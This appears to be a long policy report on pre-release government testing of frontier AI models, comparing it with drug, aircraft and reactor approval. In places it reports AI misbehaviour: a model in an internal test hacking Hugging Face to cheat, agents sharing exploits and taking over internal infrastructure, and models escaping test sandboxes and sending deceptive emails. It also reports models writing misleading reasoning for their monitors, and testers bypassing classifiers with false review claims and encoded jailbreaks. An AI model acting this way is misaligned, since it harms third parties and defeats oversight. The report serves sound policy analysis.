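Outside testers often need a version of the model without safeguards, and each extra person or computer with access gives attackers another way to steal it. The testing organisation METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A developer can lower the risk by giving testers company computers, keeping the model's weights on its own servers and logging what the testers do.

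The federal cyber benchmark is classified, so staff who discuss its details with officials need security clearances. The US government normally grants these only to citizens, and the checks often take months. A company whose best security researcher is a foreign national may have to send someone else to these discussions.

Clearances also create a problem after the meeting, because a cleared employee may learn which attack a model completed but not be allowed to describe it to the engineers who must fix the safeguard. Officials can help by providing an unclassified description of the weakness. Otherwise, the company has to either get more engineers cleared or make a broad fix that also blocks harmless work.

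### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. A list of test scores is not a safety case because it lacks an argument for why those scores show that the model is safe.

Suppose a developer claims that customers using a model on its servers cannot carry out serious cyberattacks that would otherwise be beyond them. It might support this with three smaller claims:

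- Classifiers block most dangerous requests, as attacks by skilled testers show.
- Monitoring catches most of the requests that get past the classifiers, and staff then close the accounts.
- Nobody can easily steal the weights and run the model without these protections.

Each claim needs testing, and so does the way the claims fit together. Suppose the classifiers miss 5% of dangerous requests and monitoring misses 20%. If the two fail independently, 1% of dangerous requests get past both. But a request disguised well enough to get past the classifiers may also get past monitoring. If monitoring misses half of the requests that the classifiers miss, 2.5% get past both, and a developer that tested the two separately and assumed they fail independently would report less than half the true risk.

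The three claims depend on the stated use as much as on the evidence. If the developer published the weights, all three would fail, even though the model had not changed.

#### One file for several authorities

The documents behind a safety case can serve several authorities, including the EU's AI Office, which receives the model report, but each authority needs a different selection of them.

| Item in the file | EU AI Office | US federal testers | California and New York |
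|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | Goes into the notification | Does not affect the cyber threshold | Shows whether the state law applies |
| Capability tests | Support the model report | Give officials results to repeat | Support the public report |
| Safeguard tests | Support the model report | Show which attacks to retry | Support the public report |
| Risks from internal use | Inform the risk assessment | Have no set place in the order | Go into confidential summaries |
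| Outside evaluators' findings | Support the model report | Offer a comparison with official results | Help explain the evaluators' role |

The developer can keep one full version of the risk review and prepare shorter ones from it, removing trade secrets and dangerous details where the law allows. If a late test changes a result, staff correct the full version first and then every document that uses it. This reduces the chance of giving EU and California regulators conflicting information.

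Regulators can reach different conclusions from the same file. Federal officials may decide that a model falls below their cyber threshold while the AI Office asks for more work on biological risks. The company should therefore keep the evidence separate from its arguments about each law, so that it can reuse the evidence when the legal question changes.

### Counting back from a release

The company in the 2027 calendar planned to give its model to US partners on 1 September and launch it publicly four weeks later. The September date sets the schedule for risk review, because federal access ends and the state reports are due that day.

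| Date in 2027 | Days before partners get the model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 233 | Nominate staff for clearances and agree terms with outside testers |
| 3 June | 90 | Fix the tests, settings and danger thresholds before anyone knows the results |
| 1 July | 62 | Complete the first risk assessment before staff start using the model |
| 19 July | 44 | Give internal reviewers the first full safety case |
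| 2 August | 30 | Give officials and outside testers the near-final model and the file |
| 16 August | 16 | Fix the final version and repeat the most important tests |
| 27 August | 5 | Receive the testers' written findings |
| 30 August | 2 | Make the decision and send the board committee the file, including any dissent |
| 1 September | 0 | Give partners the model and publish the state reports |

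This gives outside testers the EU code's 20 business days, but they spend only the last ten on the final version.

The schedule is weakest at the end, when findings arrive on a Friday and executives decide on the release the following Monday. If a tester reports a serious problem, the executives will have two days to get it fixed or disappoint customers who expect the model on Wednesday. The company can reduce that pressure by not promising anyone a release date.

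### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some dangers. A model can cause harm during internal use, and the risk may depend on how well the company monitors it. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

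Apollo points to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident happened much earlier in development than a final test would, so testing the finished model could not have prevented it.

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to placing outside evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, talk directly to staff, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises. In aviation, by contrast, some of the manufacturer's own employees do certification work on the regulator's behalf.

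Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

METR had already been working at Anthropic since 12 August. Over eleven weeks, its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An outsider with access only to a model could not have seen most of this.

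Even with that access, METR could only estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it warned that 1.3 or three times the earlier rate would not be surprising. If a rule applied at exactly twice the earlier rate, officials and the company could easily disagree about whether progress had reached that threshold.

A developer and an outside judge might also disagree about whether a model has reached a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

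#### How independent are they?

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in sensitive categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR's study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the removal leaves readers relying on METR's judgement for much of the case.

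Payment can also make an evaluator less independent. METR took no money from Anthropic for that study, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to publish a finding that would lose it the client.

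*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that even unpaid evaluators such as METR are not independent enough. Some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms of METR's access, but the point about authority still applies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Those examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR works under an agreement with the company it examines. METR can embarrass the company over a bad decision by publishing its findings, but it cannot stop a launch.

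Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. In his November essay on legislation, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for a law, alongside rules on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. A law could protect evaluators from losing access after an unwelcome report, which a voluntary agreement cannot reliably do.

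### How much time testers have

People were complaining about rushed testing before the federal reviews began. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, after allowing several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months to do it, and that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and care.

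Both sides could be right about different kinds of testing. A computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but an expert looking for a new way to misuse a model may need weeks. Automation helps less with that search.

Outside testers were still working quickly in 2026. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a preliminary evaluation using a small set of tasks designed for speed, including 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. Extra days with the model would have helped only if METR had used them to write harder tests.

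METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 in September, including the model's visible reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with a member of staff. This saved time, but the result depended heavily on the company's own figures. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

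A developer that wants a more independent result can have outsiders rerun a random sample of its benchmarks. If they rerun 20 of 212 benchmarks and get similar scores, the other scores become more believable. If several scores differ, both sides can spend the remaining days on the discrepancies.

### Preparing for the official test

The federal threshold covers only cyber capabilities, and a developer that fails to satisfy officials can lose weeks of sales. Managers therefore have a strong reason to put their best testers on cybersecurity, even if another danger deserves more attention.

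Suppose a company has 30 people testing a new model, and six of them spend the last month before launch answering officials' questions. If the launch date stays the same and nobody replaces them, testing loses a fifth of its staff just as the final version arrives. The company may still complete every test on its list but spend less time looking for problems the list doesn't cover.

The official release test comes too late to prevent incidents during earlier testing, however well a model scores on it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four recent cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

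No public evidence shows that a developer has moved staff away from work on biological risks or loss of control to prepare for the federal review. EU rules and the companies' own frameworks still require work on other dangers. Johnson reported that Anthropic limited staff use of one model partly because of the risk of unauthorised hacking, so the company was not preparing only for a release test.

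A company can still concentrate on cybersecurity in general even though the federal benchmark is secret. Hiring separate staff to deal with officials would protect time for other tests. The outside auditor could choose some risks that no government tests and check those first. Before each launch, the board committee could also ask for a list of the tests that staff shortened or dropped, with the reasons.

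## What do drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors show about planning around approval?

US reviews of AI models have so far lasted days or weeks. Companies that make drugs, aircraft and reactors have planned around government approval for decades, and a single decision can take from six months to several years. Officials may not accept a company's evidence, and a product may change after they have examined it. These companies have long dealt with both problems, which AI developers now face.

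### Drugs and medical devices

A US company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company normally tests the drug on people in three phases, and the third is the largest and most expensive. It can meet FDA staff before the first human tests, before the third phase, and before it applies for approval. The meeting before the third phase is especially useful because the company can find out whether its planned trial would satisfy officials before paying for it.

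Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to decide faster. In 2008, KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Priority review, which is for drugs that would treat a serious condition significantly better than existing ones, shortens the wait without lowering the standard of evidence.

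No law forces the FDA to meet these goals, and a drug does not become legal to sell when the time runs out. The agency can also reply with a list of problems, which the company must fix before applying again. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the 10 months now begin 60 days after the application arrives, so the company should plan for a year.

#### Approvals just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) investigated whether deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs too hastily. It compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting how many the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons or had to sell with a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label.

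The FDA could not reproduce the results, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and pointed out errors. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

| Version | Serious safety problems, approved near a deadline | Serious safety problems, approved at other times |
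|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few changes to the data could alter the result considerably. Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longer over drugs whose safety is doubtful, and these drugs are more likely to cause problems later whether or not there is a deadline.

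Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the follow-up's data and added other factors that could explain its results. They found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. They were not neutral either, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had published a reply to the 2008 study.

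The safety effect remains unproven, but both sides agreed that many approvals come just before the deadline. An FDA official used this as an argument against the study, saying that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. A developer facing a 30-day review can therefore expect an answer near day 30, even if officials could finish sooner.

#### The first device of a new kind

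The FDA also approves high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, or 7.2 extra months, which implies review times of about 28 and 21 months.

The extra wait adds about $6.7 million to the $94 million average cost of bringing such a device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. The delay may also discourage small companies. Private firms with revenue under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones.

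Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, but fell when the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. An earlier version of the study, Stern (2014), estimated the drop for later devices at about 40%.

A developer should find out which evidence officials will accept before producing it, much as a drug company does before its largest trial. It should also allow extra time if its model is the first with a new kind of dangerous ability. In the medical device industry, later companies benefit from published guidelines. The US framework for AI is unpublished, so the second developer with such a model may have to work out the requirements for itself.

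### Aircraft

Amodei has used aviation as his example in calling for tests of AI models. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Approvals for production and for individual aircraft build on that certificate. A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA then focuses its review on the changes and the parts they affect.

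In March 2017, the FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending the certificate it had issued for Boeing's first 737 half a century earlier. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

#### Boeing's employees as FAA representatives

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the approval. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

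The FAA has delegated some of its checks to manufacturers for more than 50 years, because their engineers know the products well and the agency has limited staff. Other countries do the same. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees acted as the FAA's authorised representatives while still on the company's payroll. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people, roughly half of them engineers.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

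Four of Boeing's representatives knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of these representatives told the FAA about the test, and the rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

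In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

#### Changes the FAA did not know about

In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.

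In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX disagreed about whether a full new certificate would have helped. Experts told a committee appointed by the transport secretary that it would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because an amended certificate let Boeing avoid many newer safety rules. But the committee also wanted reviewers to consider the combined effect of several changes, and a technical panel commissioned by the FAA warned that a seemingly small change could affect the whole aircraft and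 its crew.

The lesson for AI developers is to tell officials whenever a change makes an earlier description of the model inaccurate. Suppose officials test a model that can read a customer's files, and the developer then lets it run programs too. The officials' conclusions may no longer hold, even if the weights are identical.

Small updates can also add up. If officials exempt any update that raises a model's hacking score by less than five points, four updates of four points each would raise it by 16 points without a review. The developer should compare each new version with both the one it replaces and the last one officials fully tested.

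Outside evaluators working inside an AI company are more independent than Boeing's representatives, because another organisation employs them. They could still end up in a similar position if they learn of a danger and have no clear right or duty to report it to officials.

### Nuclear reactors

A US reactor builder can get separate approvals for different parts of a project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a design or approve a site before anyone has chosen the other. To build and run a plant, a company can apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for a combined licence. According to NRC guidance, a combined licence covers construction and, under certain conditions, operation at a specific site.

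With separate approvals, a company can find out that a site is unsuitable before it has spent billions on the plant. It also doesn't have to prove the same things again for every reactor of the same design.

An early approval can become outdated, though. NuScale, a US reactor company, applied for certification of a 50-megawatt reactor at the end of 2016 and got it in January 2023. By then its first planned US customer wanted a 77-megawatt version, which needed another approval. The NRC approved the larger version in May 2025, after the customer had cancelled its project.

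#### How long did TerraPower wait?

TerraPower, a reactor company, applied in March 2024 to build a plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the application for review in May and planned to finish by August 2026. In July 2025 it brought its target forward to the end of that year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). The NRC (2026) announced on 4 March 2026 that it had approved the plant, the first commercial reactor it had cleared for construction in nearly a decade.

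World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* says the review took 18 months, which probably refers to the technical review alone. The wait was longer on other measures:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|
| NRC accepts the application, May 2024 | Review complete, according to World Nuclear News | 18 months |
| NRC accepts the application, May 2024 | NRC approves the permit, March 2026 | 22 months |
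| TerraPower applies, March 2024 | NRC approves the permit, March 2026 | 24 months |

These figures exclude the years TerraPower spent preparing with the NRC before it applied. The agency cited those early discussions as one reason for the quick review, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates the NRC Permitting Process*. The permit covers only construction, so TerraPower still needs an operating licence.

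TerraPower began building the non-nuclear parts of its plant in June 2024, 21 months before it got permission to build the reactor.

#### The new deadlines

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines of 18 months for decisions on building and operating new reactors, and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). These deadlines run from the first required step to the final decision. The NRC has since adopted 18-month targets for new reactors, but they run only from acceptance of an application to the final safety evaluation, which comes before the decision.

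The NRC has left fixed deadlines for final decisions to a future rule. The order gave the agency until November 2026 to finish revising its regulations, but a September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts some of the final rules in February 2027. The NRC has already scheduled an 18-month review for one new project and a 17-month review for another, but a company planning a reactor should treat 18 months as a target until the agency makes it binding.

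The NRC has also capped the fees for these reviews. It had charged by the hour, so a slow review cost the applicant more. However, Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the NRC sped up some licence renewals partly by using a shorter environmental review, in which the public cannot comment on a draft.

AI developers could divide up a project for approval, as reactor companies do. A developer's methods for protecting model weights, vetting staff and monitoring for misuse change more slowly than its models. Officials could examine these methods before a model is ready, and the developer could then report only changes. Officials could then concentrate on the model in the final review.

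### Where the comparison breaks down

AI models differ from all three products in ways that affect how useful an approval can be.

| Product | How quickly it changes | How officials judge it | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | The active ingredient stays the same | Controlled trials on patients | Yes, by stopping sales |
| Aircraft | Boeing certified 12 new versions of the 737 in 50 years | Published safety standards | Yes, by grounding it |
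| Reactor | A plant can run for decades | Safety rules and analysis of possible accidents | Yes, by shutting it down |
| Frontier AI model | A successor can arrive in weeks | No agreed safety test | Only while the developer controls the weights |

Drug and reactor review times are too long for frontier AI models. If a developer released a model every six weeks, the interval between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it would release about seven models during a 10-month drug review and 13 during an 18-month reactor review. Officials would often be approving a model that its developer had already replaced.

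In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying the drug approval process would work badly for frontier models. They point out that the product is hard to define. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are two versions of one model. Several companies may also build, adapt and use the same model, so the developer that applies for approval may not control its final use.

Carpenter and Ezell also object that, while a drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs, nobody has a comparable way to estimate how often a new model will help someone carry out a major cyberattack. They add that the harm can spread well beyond the person using the model. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

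*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their work, is more favourable to approval. It argues for "earnest consideration" of the idea but lists measures that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Officials know what to test in those devices because each has a stated medical purpose, such as finding signs of disease in a scan, whereas a general-purpose model isn't limited to particular uses.

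Despite these differences, agreeing on evidence in advance makes sense for AI models, as it does for drugs and devices. It is even more important when there is no standard test, because the same results can support very different conclusions, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, officials and a developer could agree before testing starts on how to count cheating.

The lesson from aircraft matters more for AI because models change so often. The lesson from reactors applies mainly to the company's security and procedures, since an early approval of the model itself could go out of date even faster than NuScale's did.

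Mistakes in the original approval are also easier to accept when regulators can withdraw the product later. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of its second fatal crash. They could not withdraw an AI model in the same way once people had downloaded its weights.

Since late 2022, US law has let medical device makers submit a plan to the FDA for making and testing future changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, which suits products that change often. An AI developer could propose a similar agreement, under which a change that only makes the model respond faster would need a brief notice, while further training on hacking tasks would need a new test.

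## Does waiting for approval reduce risk?

Regulators check aircraft and drugs before sale partly because nobody can undo the deaths that an unsafe one causes. Some harms from a frontier model would be just as permanent. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but that won't restore a hospital's records after an attack or recover weights that thieves have copied. Officials can still approve a model after a delay, but they may be unable to reverse the harm from approving it too early.

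Developers also have less reason to wait than the public does, because waiting loses them sales, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model. To use invented numbers again, say the developer that expected a review to cost it $187 million has a model with a 5% chance of enabling an attack that does $20 billion of damage. The developer would bear $2 billion of that through lawsuits and lost customers. If a review halves the chance of an attack, it prevents $500 million of expected damage, but only $50 million of that would have fallen on the developer. The developer would therefore do better to launch at once, even though waiting would be better for society as a whole. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* similarly argues that private companies should not decide alone about models that affect national security.

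The result depends on how much a review reduces the danger. In this example, it has to cut the chance of an attack by about one percentage point to be worthwhile.

Waiting can also give defenders time to fix flaws, which was the aim of Project Glasswing. IoT For All, a technology newsletter, says the project focused particularly on open-source software, whose maintainers have never had the money or staff to keep up with skilled attackers. Defenders get this time in the partner phase, not during the 30 days of government access.

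OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that giving GPT-5.6 to many people helps defenders more than attackers, because the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It adds that this advantage may shrink as models improve at attacking. A delay may help a large bank that gets a preview but hurt a small company that isn't invited. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could check, for each serious flaw found during a preview, whether users installed the fix before attackers first exploited the flaw.

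### What government testers have found

A source told Axios that with GPT-5.6, the administration wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards. Published reports show that government testers have found weak safeguards, mostly through voluntary work that began before the 2026 order.

| System | Tester | Problem | Time to find it | Fixed before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 safeguards (2025) | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Several ways past the classifiers | Not published | Some findings came before launch and some after |
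| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | Britain's institute | More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards | About three months of testing | OpenAI made fixes throughout, across both launches |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI | Two flaws that let an attacker take over a session | Not published | No, but within one business day of the report |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Britain's institute | A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | Six hours | OpenAI made changes, but the institute could not verify the final version |
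| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Britain's institute | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Often hours | OpenAI worked to fix the reported ones |

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers got past early versions of the company's classifiers. They added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response to this jailbreak, because similar ones would still have worked if it had blocked only that one. A developer would struggle to make such a large change in the last days before a launch.

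The 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, is the best example of repeated testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British institute began in May and met the company about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) exposed seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI added fixes before launch.

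The two flaws CAISI found in the same product are evidence for testing, but they don't show that waiting for approval reduces risk. CAISI found them in the released version, though early access had helped it understand the design. It first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and got an attack that worked about half the time.

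Later results are less reassuring. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. For GPT-5.6, the British institute expected further testing to find more jailbreaks like those it had reported. Its testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, which real attackers cannot, so an attacker might need weeks to find what the testers found in hours. Still, the testing led to fixes for particular jailbreaks but did not show that few remained.

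Longer testing doesn't guarantee a better result either. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower one within days of its launch. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed attack plans (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

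Pre-release testing finds problems, and developers fix many of them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and in each case in the table the developer made the fixes voluntarily. The table includes no case in which officials held back a model until its developer fixed something it would otherwise have left alone. Testers could show whether a longer wait helps by publishing how many serious flaws they find in each week of a review. If they find nearly all of them in the first week of a four-week review, the remaining three weeks add little.

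### Dangers that begin inside the company

Several incidents in 2026 started well before a release review would have begun. In the Hugging Face breach, a model in an internal OpenAI test searched for secret information that would help it cheat. According to OpenAI, the model used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* adds that OpenAI found agents had taken over some of its internal infrastructure several weeks before the breach, but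 kept training and evaluating the models.

Some powerful models never reach a release review because their developers don't plan to sell them. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios, 2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios, 2026). That model was more powerful than Astra, which OpenAI had released five days earlier after a review by officials.

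#### Staff concerns about unreleased models

By late November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

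Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The article shows that a ban on release would leave much of the danger in place, but Mills relied on anonymous sources and did not survey the staff, so it cannot show how common their views are.

The US framework may make internal use riskier. Nolan reported that companies were told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that employees would have limited access to a model during its review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that this could push companies to run earlier, less safe versions internally, according to Transformer. The framework also discourages early submission, which could shorten the whole process.

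A release review can still be worthwhile even if it misses these dangers, because release adds the risk of misuse by the public. The model's users grow from a few thousand employees to millions of people, some of whom want to cause harm.

Reviews carry their own risks because testers often remove a model's safeguards. For cybersecurity tests in July, the British institute gave models internet access and turned off key safeguards. During the tests, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, Nolan reported. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sending deceptive emails. In a case OpenAI described, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

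There is no complete public list of serious incidents that records the stage at which each began. Such a list would show where reviewers could prevent the most harm. If most incidents began in training or internal use, putting testers at those stages would do more good than lengthening the release review.

### Rivals and open-weight models

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described the objection in June that American developers could face a government speed limit that Chinese rivals do not. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for cybersecurity alone at six to seven months.

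| Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-and-a-half-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6's preview | 14% | 7% |
| 19 days, as with Fable 5's withdrawal | 21% | 10% |
| 30 days, the order's maximum | 33% | 15% |

It is disputed whether US models lead in cybersecurity. Axios reported in June that two evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best US models. Epoch's later figure suggests a US lead, perhaps because Epoch used different tests.

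Delays can also add up. If each 30-day review pushes back work on the next model by 30 days, three reviews use up a 90-day lead. The reported limits on staff access would have a smaller effect. If a new model speeds up work by 20%, as assumed for Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff would lose about five days of progress by going 30 days without it.

Holding back a US model may also slow some rivals. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, but only if they have access to the stronger model. Transformer reports that ByteDance's founder has ruled out distilling US models even if that means falling behind domestic rivals, which suggests that some of those rivals do it.

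A short lead also weakens the case for waiting. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model three months later, a review can only postpone the danger, and its benefit depends on what defenders fix in the meantime. The reported exemption for open-weight models limits the benefit of review in the same way. According to Transformer, the Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering including them after all. Even then, a voluntary US scheme could not make a Chinese company submit its model.

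Axios also noted a surge in the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, but linked it to customers' efforts to cut costs. The June shutdown is a better test of whether delays drive customers away. Researchers could count how many of the businesses that lost Fable 5 on 12 June moved to a Chinese model and stayed there after 1 July.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

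A developer that waits alone loses customers to rivals that don't wait. In the earlier example, it permanently lost 40% of its margin for each day of delay, or $240 million over 30 days. If every rival waited too and the share of margin lost fell to 10%, the loss would be $60 million. Each company might accept the smaller loss, but none can make the others wait.

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Companies have still sometimes slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August, and *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

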